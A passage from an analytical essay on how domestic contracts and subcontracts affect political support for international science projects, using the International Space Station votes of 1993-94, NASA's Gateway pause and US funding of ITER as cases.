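People supported an increase in aid more when the money would be spent nearby, and opposed a cut more when the loss would be local. They also felt more warmly towards senators who had fought for local money. But Heinrich and Peterson told people where the money was going, so the experiment measures how voters react to this information, not whether they would come across it in ordinary life.

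Senators gained credit even when the cut went ahead. Legislators can therefore benefit from protesting against a withdrawal without stopping it, and may have little reason to use their influence to win the votes that would stop it. This weakens the last step in the argument, because loud local opposition to leaving a project may not mean that anyone has tried hard to keep the country in it.

### Subcontracts and maps of suppliers

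Large contractors often publish maps that show suppliers in nearly every state. *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, a blog post, quotes the journalist James Fallows on the reasoning behind them. By this reasoning, a $10 million parts contract wins one representative's support, two $5 million contracts in different districts are twice as good, and three $3 million contracts are better still. Fallows adds that an attempt to cut the B-2 bomber in the late 1980s failed once it was clear that firms in 46 states were working on it.

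In *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025) measured what such contracts do for local economies. They linked about 1.4 million US defence subcontracts to the prime contracts that paid for them. The prime contractor and the subcontractor were in different states in 71 percent of cases, which accounted for 78 percent of the money. Subcontracting therefore spreads defence money much more widely than a list of prime contracts would suggest.

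Subcontract spending has a much weaker effect on jobs than prime contract spending. Park and colleagues compared counties that started with different shares of defence work as national spending rose and fell. Over four years, a rise in prime contract spending equal to 1 percent of a county's earnings raised employment by about 0.16 percent, against 0.04 percent for the same rise in subcontract spending. Creating one job for one year took $200,000 to $300,000 of prime contract spending and about $900,000 of subcontract spending. Records from individual firms also show smaller and shorter-lived gains in employment and sales after a subcontract than after a prime contract.

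Most subcontract money goes to larger firms and to manufacturers, which hire fewer extra people when they win an order, but this explains only 30 to 40 percent of the gap in employment. Park and colleagues suggest that firms also hire less because subcontracting relationships are unstable, so they can't count on another order. These firms also have less reason to lobby for the project, since their future doesn't depend on it.

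In one of their examples, Boeing in St. Louis, Missouri, won an $88 million contract for aircraft parts in 2016. Boeing passed about a quarter of the money on to subcontractors, and the ten largest were in eight other states. The table applies the average costs per job-year to this contract, but averages are only a rough guide to any single order.

| State | Money | Implied job-years |
|---|---|---|
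| Missouri (Boeing, after paying subcontractors) | $66.2 million | 220 to 330 |
| Alabama (one firm) | $6.0 million | 7 |
| California (one firm) | $2.6 million | 3 |
| Kansas (three firms) | $1.7 million | 2 |

A map of these suppliers would overstate how widely the work is spread, because it would mark nine states, and the eight outside Missouri would share about 18 job-years. Kansas has the most firms of those eight, with three, but they would support about two job-years in total. A map of prime contracts alone would understate the spread by showing the whole $88 million in Missouri. Machay and Steinberg admit a similar problem in their NASA data, since a company can win a contract in one state and do the work in another.

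Park and colleagues studied employment, not votes, so Fallows could still be right about Congress. Legislators may react to the map without asking how many jobs it represents, especially if a lobbyist shows it to them. But a government determined to leave a project could check the figures, and would find that most of the marked districts had little to lose.

The count of 46 states with US ITER awards gives a state with one small research award the same weight as a state where a factory depends on the reactor. A more useful map would show how much money each district has yet to receive, separate prime contracts from subcontracts, and compare the total with the size of the local economy.

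## The International Space Station: contracts across the United States

The space station is a better test than votes on NASA's whole budget of whether contracts prevent withdrawal, because Congress voted repeatedly on ending the station itself, which would have broken a promise to other countries. Japan, Canada and nine European states had agreed in 1988 to supply hardware worth $8 billion at their own expense. In *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress, Smith (2003) counts 22 attempts between 1991 and 2000 to end the programme through NASA's funding bills, all of which failed.

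### How NASA divided the work

NASA split most of the American part of the station into four work packages and gave each to a different centre. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Names Space Station Contractors* listed the prime contractors that NASA chose in December 1987. McDonnell Douglas won $1.9 billion of work on the frame, propulsion and navigation, under the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Rocketdyne, near Los Angeles, won $1.6 billion for the power system, under the Lewis centre in Ohio. Boeing won $750 million for the modules, under the Marshall centre in Huntsville, Alabama. General Electric, in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, was to build a satellite platform under the Goddard centre in Maryland.

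The Los Angeles Times' *4 Firms to Build Station in Space* (1987) reported that about 12,000 jobs were expected, half in California and the rest in six other states. Subcontractors would do about half the work.

In 1991 a House subcommittee tried to move nearly all of the station's $2 billion to housing, veterans' hospitals and other programmes in the same bill. NASA responded that 2,000 businesses in 40 states benefited from the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions in O.C. Pacts Ride on Space Lab Fight*. The full House restored $1.9 billion.

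Most of those businesses can't have received much. Across all of NASA's programmes, five states (California, Texas, Florida, Maryland and Alabama) received 70 percent of prime contract spending in fiscal 1987, according to *Space Power Volume 11 Number 1 1992* (1992). The station had large workforces in a few places and small orders in many others, so legislators' votes on it can help show which of these matter to them.

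### The votes of June 1993

In 1992 the House voted 237 to 181 to keep the station. By the following summer NASA had admitted that the station's cost had grown by another $1 billion, and 114 new members had joined the House after an election campaign about the federal deficit. On 23 June 1993 Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, proposed removing nearly all the station's money from NASA's authorisation bill. He lost by 215 to 216. Five days later he tried again on the appropriations bill and lost by 196 to 220.

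AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) lists every member who voted on 28 June to end the station, and their states. AIP published a similar list for a vote a year later. Counting the names gives the following shares of the members who voted.

| State | Main link to the station | Votes to end it, 1993 | Votes to end it, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Marshall centre, Boeing | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
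| Texas | Johnson centre, McDonnell Douglas | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Florida | Kennedy launch site | 1 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| California | McDonnell Douglas, Rocketdyne | 14 of 48 | 11 of 52 |
| Ohio | Lewis centre | 7 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Maryland | Goddard centre | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Pennsylvania | General Electric, until about 1991 | 11 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| New York | Small orders | 22 of 31 | 16 of 30 |
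| Whole House | | 196 of 416 | 155 of 433 |

In 1993, 57 of the 59 voting members from Alabama, Texas and Florida supported the station. The rest of the House voted 194 to 163 to end it. If the three states had split like the rest, the station would have lost by about 226 to 190.

A general southern liking for space or big federal projects can't explain this. Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina had no managing centre or prime contractor, and 20 of their 28 members who voted chose to end the station.

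It is less certain that the contracts were responsible. All three loyal states have a large NASA centre, which employs people permanently whichever firm wins the next order. Florida ran none of the work packages, and its main interest was the launches from Kennedy. Texans also had the Superconducting Super Collider to protect, and some may have traded votes for the station for votes for the collider. A country that makes magnets for ITER has firms with contracts but usually no comparable centre, so contracts alone probably protect a project less than the station's record suggests.

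Pennsylvania fits the idea that only future spending wins votes. General Electric won one of the four packages in 1987, but by 1991 it was not among the station's three prime contractors. In 1993, most of the state's members of Congress who voted on the station voted to end it.

### California and New York

California looks like the clearest case of contracts failing to secure votes. It had more station work than any other state, with about 4,300 jobs, but 18 of its 52 House members voted on 23 June to end the project. A Los Angeles Times column that week, *Local and Global Reasons to Fund a Space Station*, suggested that these members were confused or thought they were too important to vote for other Californians' jobs.

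The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) lists California's votes by name and the national totals by party. These figures let us compare Californians with members of the same party from other states, which is a fairer comparison.

| Votes for the station, 23 June 1993 | California | Rest of the House |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 15 of 30 (50%) | 89 of 227 (39%) |
| Republicans | 18 of 21 (86%) | 94 of 152 (62%) |

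If California's members had voted like their parties in the rest of the country, about 25 of them would have supported the station, instead of 33. The station survived by one vote, so the extra eight were enough to save it. Texas, Florida and Alabama, which together had a similar number of members, supplied about 30 extra votes five days later, by a rougher calculation that ignores party.

One likely reason for the difference is that California had 52 districts, but its station jobs were concentrated around two plants, in Huntington Beach and Canoga Park. Every member from Orange County, which includes Huntington Beach, voted for the station. A representative from the far north of the state had little more at stake locally than one from Oregon.

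Anthony Beilenson, a Democrat from the Los Angeles suburbs, voted to end the station even though Vice President Al Gore lobbied him in person on the day of the first vote. Beilenson said that many station workers lived in his district, so distance from the work doesn't explain his vote. He said the station wasn't a wise use of taxes at that time, but he voted for it a year later.

In New York, by contrast, the contract figures became an argument against the station. NASA told the state's members of Congress that the station brought New York $19.38 million in contracts and 153 jobs. Charles Schumer, then a Democratic representative, read the figures out in the House, calculated that each job cost taxpayers $126,666, and called this a good reason to oppose the station (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993).

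New York's 153 jobs averaged about five for each of its 31 districts. More than 70 percent of the state's members voted to end the station, compared with 47 percent of the whole House. The contracts may have had no effect on their votes, but they gave Schumer an argument. A contractor map helps a project only if the local figures are impressive, and they probably weren't in most of the states on NASA's map.

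Spreading contracts widely also invites accusations of waste. In 1992, David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, called the station "a flying pork machine" and said it was popular because NASA had placed contracts in a majority of congressional districts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *THE HOUSE* (1992).

### Why the Super Collider lost

In the same week that the station survived by one vote, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Super Collider, as AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reported. Handberg attributes the station's survival to its contracts across the country and the collider's defeat to its image as a Texas project.

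The roll call supports a narrower version of this. The small orders scattered over 40 states seem to have won few votes, at least in New York. The station's advantage was that it had strong support in several states, while the collider had it only in Texas, which had 30 seats in the House. Texas, Florida and Alabama together had 60 seats, and California, where support for the station was weaker but still unusually high, had another 52.

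The Senate's votes in 1992 are harder to reconcile with Handberg's explanation. It approved the station by 63 votes to 34 and the collider by 62 to 32, according to AIP. The collider was already a Texas project, and Texas had only two of the hundred senators. If the spread of contracts across states had decided these votes, the collider should have done much worse. Party leaders, committee bargains and senators' views of the science may all have mattered more in the Senate.

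### What made support secure

The station's margin in the House fell sharply between 1992 and June 1993 and then grew for the next three years.

| Vote | For the station | Against |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 237 | 181 |
| 23 June 1993 | 216 | 215 |
| 28 June 1993 | 220 | 196 |
| June 1994 | 278 | 155 |
| May 1996 | 286 | 127 |

(The bills differed, so small changes between these votes don't mean much.)

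Lobbying by the president's team probably saved the station in June 1993. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, said he had made more than 100 calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the first vote, and Gore spoke to about two dozen. The station won that vote by 216 to 215, so converting one member would have been enough to change the result. The Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs a Smaller Space Station* reported that a McDonnell Douglas spokesman credited the White House after the second vote. The contracts hadn't changed in the five days between the votes, so they can't explain why the margin grew from one vote to 24. But absences account for much of that growth, since 15 fewer members voted, and the station gained only four votes while its opponents lost 19.

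The party totals show little sign that members simply followed a president of their own party. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, 127 Republicans and 110 Democrats voted for the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Vote Keeps Construction of Space Station Going*. On 23 June 1993, under Clinton, 112 Republicans and 104 Democrats did. Support fell more among Republicans, but it also fell among Democrats despite Clinton's endorsement. It fell even though the same firms held the prime contracts, and lawmakers attributed the decline to the deficit and the large number of new members.

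Clinton had ordered a cheaper design early in 1993, and it won over some doubters. Louis Stokes, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the subcommittee for NASA's budget, said his support depended on NASA making management reforms immediately. But the scaled-down station received 21 fewer votes in the House in June 1993 than the more expensive version had a year earlier. The redesign may have prevented a defeat, but it didn't produce a comfortable majority at the time.

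Russia's partnership came too late to explain the station's survival that June, since the White House announced a preliminary agreement only in September. The partnership is a much better explanation of what happened next. Smith describes how it made the station part of American foreign policy, as a way to support Russia's economy and discourage it from selling missile technology. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) credits the result to the Russian agreement, the redesign, cost-cutting and an intensive effort by the White House and NASA, and doesn't mention contracts.

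NASA had meanwhile made the contracts less widely spread. Each of the three prime contractors had reported to a different centre, which made costs hard to control. In August 1993 NASA replaced them with one, Boeing, and made Johnson the only host centre. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that this created new uncertainty for thousands of jobs in southern California. Yet over the following year opposition in the House fell by about a fifth, both among California's members (from 14 votes to 11) and overall (from 196 to 155). It should have grown if widely spread prime contracts had been sustaining support for the station. McDonnell Douglas and Rocketdyne could still hope for subcontracts from Boeing, so their actual work may have changed less than their loss of prime-contractor status suggests.

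By 1996 the House had promised to fund the station until its planned completion in 2002. Roemer conceded in that year's debate, which NASA Watch (1996) reprinted, that members on both sides could reuse their speeches from 1992 or 1994. Opponents did have one new argument, which was that Russia might leave the project if Boris Yeltsin lost the coming Russian election. NASA estimated that a Russian withdrawal would cost another $2 billion and delay the station by 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs $1.8 Billion for Space Station*. The partnership had made the station easier to defend, but it also left the project dependent on Russian politics.

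A steadier budget probably helped too. In 1993 the White House and Congress settled on about $2.1 billion a year. By Smith's figures, Congress provided 13 percent less than NASA requested for the station from fiscal 1988 to 1993, and 3 percent more than it requested from 1994 to 1998. The prime contractors were at work for nearly all of the earlier period but didn't prevent those cuts. They did help save the station, because without the strongholds it would have been cancelled in June 1993, before the Russian agreement existed.

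### What the partners lost in 2001

Keeping the United States in the project didn't ensure that the partners got what it had promised them. In 2001 NASA discovered that finishing the station would cost $4.8 billion more than it had expected. The new Bush administration refused to provide the extra money. It cancelled one American module and indefinitely postponed several other parts, including living quarters and a vehicle that could bring the crew home in an emergency.

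Without that vehicle, the station could have a permanent crew of only three instead of seven. Running the station took two and a half people's time, which left half of one person's time for research. Some of the four lost places were meant for European, Japanese and Canadian astronauts, and Smith reports that their governments were deeply concerned. Congress still provided about $2.1 billion for the station in fiscal 2002, so an American contractor could keep most of its business even though the partners lost much of their reason for joining.

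### Gateway: money protected, partners left waiting

In a more recent dispute, the effect of the domestic constituency is even easier to distinguish from that of the partnership. The United States planned to build Gateway, a small space station orbiting the Moon, with Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent and reducing support for the International Space Station. It also proposed ending Gateway and retiring the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion crew capsule after their third mission.

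Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for NASA, led the effort to save them. Congress put $9.995 billion for NASA into the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July. According to Spaceflight Now's *Republican-backed reconciliation bill passes, includes funding for ISS, Artemis programs*, this included $4.1 billion for the rocket, $2.6 billion for Gateway and $1.25 billion for the International Space Station. Another $1 billion was for improvements at NASA's human spaceflight centres, including $300 million for Johnson in Texas and $250 million for Kennedy in Florida. SpaceQ quoted a clause requiring NASA to commit at least $750 million to Gateway in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028.

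In January 2026 Congress also rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA's regular budget, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) credits a campaign for space science that sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, so contractors weren't the only ones lobbying. Gateway had $1.15 billion for the year, but only $50 million of it came from the regular budget. The rest came from the law that Cruz had shaped.

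But two months later, in March, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman announced that the agency would pause Gateway "in its current form" and build a base on the Moon's surface for $20 billion over seven years. Some of the money would come from Gateway, according to Bloomberg's *NASA’s Isaacman Says Agency Confident It Has Funds for Moon Base* (2026). In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the main American living module. It isn't clear how NASA can do this and still meet the law's minimum spending on Gateway, unless work that reuses Gateway's hardware counts.

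Three weeks before the announcement, Cruz's committee approved a bill that supported NASA's changes to the Moon programme and called for a surface base, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). The bill mentioned Gateway only once, in a request for NASA to give an update on its status, The Spokesman-Review reported. It would also keep the International Space Station in operation until 2032.

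The support model explains this reversal well. A Moon base needs engineers in Houston and equipment from the same aerospace industry, so spending on it can replace spending on Gateway. According to *Gateway не построят как планировали* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, by August Northrop Grumman was due to build three demonstration missions with power, communications and control systems from HALO. In November NASA chose eight companies to compete for a decade of cargo deliveries to the Moon. Legislators whose districts can expect this work have little financial reason to fight for Gateway.

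Even the domestic lobby protected total spending better than it protected individual contracts. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) lists four systems that NASA planned to cancel or reuse elsewhere, with contracts worth $5.9 billion. One was a more powerful upper stage for the rocket. Congress had ordered NASA to design it in 2015, and Boeing's contract for it had grown to almost $2 billion.

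There were also good reasons to end Gateway. The value of the four contracts had more than doubled. HALO had corrosion throughout its main structure, and the inspector general expected it to arrive in July 2031, about six years late. If ending Gateway was the right decision, it was fortunate that its lobby was weak. But the partners still couldn't rely on the 2025 law, even though Congress had written a minimum annual payment into it.

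The partners had no comparable offer of replacement work when NASA made its announcement. Europe had already built some of its components and was developing others, in return for an agreed three astronaut flights to Gateway. Josef Aschbacher, the head of ESA, said he would have to renegotiate these flights as places on missions to the lunar surface. He told AFP that the talks would cover how many seats Europe could have and what it would have to contribute for them (*Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*). In June ESA was still going ahead with its Gateway hardware, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (*Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway*, 2026).

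NASA has said it will reuse what it can and count on the partners to support its new goals. But in June it had not decided whether or how to reuse the American hardware, and the inspector general had not yet assessed the effects on international partners. Canada had promised to supply a robotic arm, Canadarm3, for Gateway, and the arm's developer began adapting the technology for the lunar surface. In November Canada was still considering what to do with its $1.68 billion stake in the arm and Gateway, according to Boucher (2026) in *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*.

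## ITER: paying in components instead of cash

NASA could pause Gateway by itself because it led the project, but no ITER member could do the same. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) lets the seven members end the project early only if they all agree. Each member has also promised to make particular parts of the reactor, so if one stops paying, the others may be short of a magnet or a cooling system as well as money. Members spend most of their contributions in their own economies, so if domestic work can build political support for a project, it should have done so for ITER.

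### How a component becomes a contribution

The members negotiated their shares before concluding the agreement. Europe took about 45.5 percent of the construction, and the other six members took about 9.1 percent each. According to the ITER Organization, the members divided up the machine based on what each wanted to make and what its industry could make.

ITER's seven members contribute magnets, pumps, buildings and other components, but the same part costs different amounts in different countries and years. To measure contributions on a common scale, the members created the ITER Unit of Account. Each component has a fixed credit value in these units, and a member meets its share by delivering components whose credits add up to it. *ITER Project* (Farineau, 2011) equated about 2 million units with €3.15 billion, so one unit was then worth roughly €1,570.

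The ITER Organization assigns work to a member's Domestic Agency through an agreement called a Procurement Arrangement, which sets out the credit value, the technical specification and the rules for managing the work. The ITER Organization planned about 140 of them. Some give the agency a detailed design that its factories only have to build. Others give it a conceptual design to finish, or just a list of what the component must do. The agency then invites bids from industry, signs the contracts, pays the bills and delivers the part to France.

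The credit for a component stays the same whatever the component costs to build. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pump system carries a credit of 100,000 units, or about €157 million. If the member's firms can build it for €120 million, the member still meets €157 million of its obligation. If the price rises to €300 million, the member pays the extra €143 million itself and gets no more credit.

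### One magnet, from Japan to California to France

The central solenoid is a stack of six magnets in the middle of the reactor that drives an electric current through the hot fuel. In December 2009 Japan signed an arrangement to supply its superconducting cable, and in March 2010 the United States signed one to supply the magnets. The American Domestic Agency, US ITER, is part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. General Atomics made the magnets at its factory in Poway, near San Diego.

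Each of the six modules contains about 3.7 miles of Japanese cable and weighs more than 135 tons. Manufacturing took 15 years, according to *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion's Construction Supply Chain*, an article in the American construction magazine ENR. Nikolai Norausky, General Atomics' programme manager, said that many of the company's suppliers were handling the largest, heaviest or most precise jobs in their field. The first two modules reached France in 2021 and the sixth in September 2025. US ITER shipped the last connecting parts in the spring of 2026, sixteen years after the arrangement was made. General Atomics also made a seventh module as a spare.

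General Atomics could not simply choose another cable supplier if the cable was late or faulty. The cable was Japan's contribution, so its makers had contracts with the Japanese agency. General Atomics would have had to report a problem to Oak Ridge, which would have raised it with the factory through the ITER Organization or the Japanese agency.

### What members gain from paying in kind

Members contribute components partly to keep the money at home. According to the ITER Organization, they also want to train their industries for the demonstration fusion reactors they expect to build themselves after ITER. This explains why several members wanted to make part of the same difficult component. A country that contributed only cash would own a share of the results but might not have a factory that could make the magnets.

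Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, says another advantage is that exchange rates don't affect the size of a member's contribution. If a member's currency falls by a fifth, for example, it still owes the same magnet.

Paying in kind also makes each member responsible for its own cost overruns. If a Korean shipyard spends twice what it expected on a steel vessel, Korea pays the extra, and no other parliament has to deal with it. In a cash-funded project, the same overrun would lead to a request for more money from every member, and each request would be an occasion to argue about leaving. This is probably the greatest advantage of in-kind contributions for keeping a project together, and it doesn't depend on lobbying by suppliers.

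Paying in components also means that nobody knows what ITER costs. The ITER Organization arrived at an early estimate of about €13 billion by scaling up Europe's forecast for its own share, as if all the manufacturing happened in Europe. ENR reports that the European Commission's current figure is about €22 billion, and mentions outside estimates as high as $65 billion, which ITER officials dispute. American prices give a figure of that size. The US share is one-eleventh of the project and has a budget of $6.5 billion, so at American prices the whole project would cost more than $70 billion. Chinese or Indian factories may well make their parts for much less, but this can't be checked in ITER's own accounts because the spending is recorded in seven national budgets.

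The figure of 90 percent in kind describes the original credit values, and it overstates the share of American spending that stays in the United States. According to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget document that the department sent to Congress in 2026, cash for the ITER Organization makes up $1.313 billion of the American total, or about 20 percent. This cash pays for staff, assembly in France and other common expenses.

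### What split procurement costs

Dividing the work to suit seven members has produced factories that a single buyer would not have built. Six Domestic Agencies supply the superconductor for the 18 large coils around the reactor chamber to just two winding lines. Before winding, a factory has to enclose the cable in a metal jacket. According to Farineau's slides, by June 2011 China, Japan and Russia had each set up a line for this, and Europe and the United States were starting theirs. South Korea was negotiating with Japan, presumably to use the Japanese line, which would make five jacketing lines for one product.

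The extra lines gave more countries a rare skill, which was part of the purpose, and a breakdown at one plant would not have stopped all the others. But members had to tool up and test each line separately, and every additional factory is another place where the cable can come out slightly different.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the hot fuel, has a similar problem. It consists of nine sectors of roughly 400 tonnes each that workers must weld into a ring. Korea signed for its part in November 2008, and Europe signed for seven sectors a year later. Two of Europe's sectors have since moved to Korea, so Europe now supplies five and Korea four. The agreement allows such changes if the members concerned consent and the overall cost shares stay the same. Members can therefore reassign work when a component runs into trouble, but the ITER Organization can't order them to.

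Mistakes tend to appear where one member's part meets another's. In 2021 workers in France joined a vessel sector to its thermal shield and two large coils, aligning the parts of the 1,200-tonne assembly to within a millimetre. The parts for the nine such assemblies come from Korea, Japan and Europe. If two parts don't fit, the fault may lie with either factory, each backed by a different government, or with the specification.

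The ITER Organization's Director-General is in a weak position to deal with these problems. The agreement makes the Director-General responsible for the quality of the components, but the Domestic Agencies have their own staff and budgets and hold the contracts with industry. A factory that falls behind answers to its Domestic Agency. If the agency itself falls behind, the agreement provides for consultation and mediation, and for arbitration only if both sides accept it.

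The plan that the members approved in 2010 scheduled the reactor's first plasma for November 2019. ENR now reports a date of 2034. In November 2021 the ITER Organization told its governing council that late deliveries of major components had made a delay unavoidable. Its annual report for that year attributes the late deliveries to the pandemic and to technical trouble with parts that nobody had made before. A first-of-its-kind reactor would have faced both problems however its parts were bought. Split procurement probably made the delays longer and harder to manage, but there is no comparable reactor with a single owner to check this against.

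### Who checks the spending

ITER's Financial Audit Board, with one member from each party, examines the annual accounts, and every two years the council appoints an independent assessor to review the management. Both report to the council. They examine the ITER Organization, and the assessor works from its records, but the Domestic Agencies spend most of the money. Each member's own auditors are largely responsible for checking those agencies.

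American reviews found that the US share of ITER would cost far more than first expected. In January 2008 the Department of Energy expected it to cost between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion. In 2013 Congress asked for a review, and the department's committee concluded that $4 billion to $6.5 billion would probably cover it. In 2017 the department approved a budget of $2.5 billion for the hardware needed for first plasma. It did not set a budget for the entire share until December 2023, when it chose $6.5 billion, the top of the 2013 range. That total includes $1.36 billion of contingency.

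The department lists design changes, regulation, poor leadership at the ITER Organization before 2015 and funding constraints among the causes of the overrun. Some of the overrun therefore comes from governments paying too slowly. A factory that receives only half its money one year has to pay for its building and specialists for longer, so the same magnet costs more.

In June 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a new cost and schedule to its council. A US-led team, with experts from several members, assessed the proposal and reported that autumn. The US Department of Energy says the assessment is one input to its current review of whether ITER fits American fusion strategy. A review that any partner would welcome as good management can therefore also give a partner reasons to leave.

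### The map of 800 companies

US ITER's *Industry Impact* (February 2026), a two-page fact sheet, reports that more than 800 companies in 46 states have contributed to the American share. US ITER depends on Congress for its budget, so this is advocacy, much like the list of businesses in 40 states that NASA produced for the space station. The number may well be correct, but it includes every company that has ever contributed, even any that finished work years ago.

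The fact sheet gives no dollar values for contracts, but its list of key contracts and awards gives some indication of how concentrated they are. The list names companies at 33 locations in only 18 states, with four in California and three each in Connecticut, Florida and Pennsylvania. At least 28 of the 46 states with suppliers therefore have no contract that US ITER considers key.

US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) puts the total awarded to American industry, universities and national laboratories at more than $1.5 billion. Even if companies had received all of it, 800 of them would have averaged about $1.9 million each over more than fifteen years. A few firms built very large components, so the typical supplier must have received far less, and few companies would lobby in Washington to defend so small an amount.

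Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by contrast, employs the people who run US ITER and will still be there when today's orders are finished. Two of the listed contractors are in the same small city. The space station votes suggested that a permanent centre like this wins more political support than scattered orders do. ITER has only one obvious centre of this kind in the United States, or perhaps two with San Diego, while the station had them in several states.

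### What Congress did when the money was threatened

In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the American contribution to ITER by more than 60 percent. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* linked the cut to the department's reassessment of ITER. Congress provided more than twice the amount requested. In 2026 the administration again asked for the lower amount.

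| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contribution to ITER | 200.0 | 77.5 | 170.7 | 77.5 |
| All other fusion research | 590.0 | 667.3 | 635.0 | 677.8 |
| Total | 790.0 | 744.8 | 805.7 | 755.3 |

Congress gave ITER $93 million more than the administration requested, and the rest of the fusion programme $32 million less. Compared with 2025, though, ITER's funding fell 15 percent and funding for other fusion research rose 8 percent. The increase over the request would be consistent with ITER having effective defenders, but Congress may simply have split the difference between the request and the 2025 figures, as legislators often do with a request they dislike.

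Budget figures can't show who asked for the money. If American suppliers campaigned for ITER in 2025, they did so during a much larger fight over federal science funding, in which universities and laboratories were defending many programmes.

The clearest intervention on record came from Charles Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican whose district includes Oak Ridge and who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the energy department's spending bill. When the House Appropriations Committee considered the 2027 bill, Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, proposed cutting the department's Office of Science, which pays for ITER, to the level the president wanted. Fleischmann strongly opposed the amendment and the committee rejected it on a voice vote, according to the American Public Power Association, a group of electric utilities. The bill would give the office $8.53 billion, against a request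 of $7.14 billion, according to *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, from the House Science Committee.

Fleischmann is a pivotal legislator because he can change a budget before anyone else votes on it. One such member with a laboratory in his district may help ITER more than suppliers in 46 states. But he was defending the whole Office of Science, and Oak Ridge has plenty of other work, including a new fusion materials experiment that the department is funding now. If Congress moved ITER's money to other projects at Oak Ridge, the laboratory could lose no funding overall, and Fleischmann would have little local reason to object.

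The administration's request for 2027 already offers replacement spending of this kind. It would take $93 million from ITER and add $58 million to domestic fusion research, including $35 million for partnerships with private companies. The partnership money is well aimed because it would go to the same sorts of firms that make parts for ITER, and in some cases probably to the same firms.

ITER still did better than in the 2008 budget, when Congress gave it nothing. The United States did not sign its first Procurement Arrangements until June 2009, but by 2025 the project had factories and finished magnets. Comparing two budgets gives only weak evidence that this progress explains the difference in funding.

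### After the magnet left California

General Atomics has delivered the solenoid, the best-known American component, and the reactor will not produce its first plasma for another eight years. Only future spending counts in the support model, so the company now has much less at stake, and some of its suppliers have nothing left to deliver.

General Atomics may now even benefit from less funding for ITER. It also runs DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego funded by the Department of Energy. The department wants $95 million for DIII-D's operation and research in 2027, more than it wants for the entire US contribution to ITER. The money for both comes from the same fusion budget. While the company was building the solenoid, it could benefit from an increase for either project. From now on, more money for ITER is more likely to mean less for DIII-D.

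The American work as a whole is a little over 54 percent complete, according to US ITER, with heating, vacuum, cooling and diagnostic systems still in production. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives December 2035 as the expected end of hardware construction. About $2.5 billion of the hardware budget was still to come after 2026. Even if this sum includes all the contingency and none of it is needed, more than $1.1 billion would remain.

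So ITER will still have a domestic constituency after the solenoid ships, but it will consist of different contractors in different places. The department awarded the largest contract for the heating system's waveguides, the tubes that carry microwaves to the reactor, only in fiscal 2025, and the winner has years of work ahead. Whether the new contractors can match General Atomics's political influence depends on their size and location. A dozen medium-sized orders in a dozen states would support about as many engineers as one large magnet, but they would probably persuade fewer legislators to support the project.

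ITER's success in training its suppliers also weakens its support. The ITER Organization's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, said in 2025 that the number of fusion companies in the world had grown from perhaps five to about 45 in a decade, and that they were using ITER's suppliers. Private fusion companies raised $2.2 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), eleven times what Congress gave ITER that year. A firm that learned to bend superconducting cable for ITER can now sell the same skill to a start-up in Massachusetts, so losing the ITER order would hurt it less.

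Members of Congress have started to hear the opposing argument. The same paper suggests they might ask whether advances by private companies should change American participation in ITER, and what the United States should do if the project is late again. Those questions would have had little force in 2007, when there was hardly any private fusion industry to compare ITER with.

### Staying a member without sending cash

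The United States would save little by formally leaving ITER. Any member except Europe, the host, has been able to give notice since October 2017, ten years after the agreement came into force. But a member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves after the reactor starts running, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling it. As written, these terms are much stricter than those of the space station agreement.

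Not paying is easier, because the other members can do little except complain and seek mediation. After 2026, Congress still had to provide about $3.2 billion of the American budget. The Department of Energy expects to finish in late 2039, so Congress would have to provide an average of about $250 million in each of the thirteen budgets from 2027. It provided $171 million in 2026, after revising the figure upward. At the $77.5 million a year that the administration wants, the United States would need more than forty years to provide the rest.

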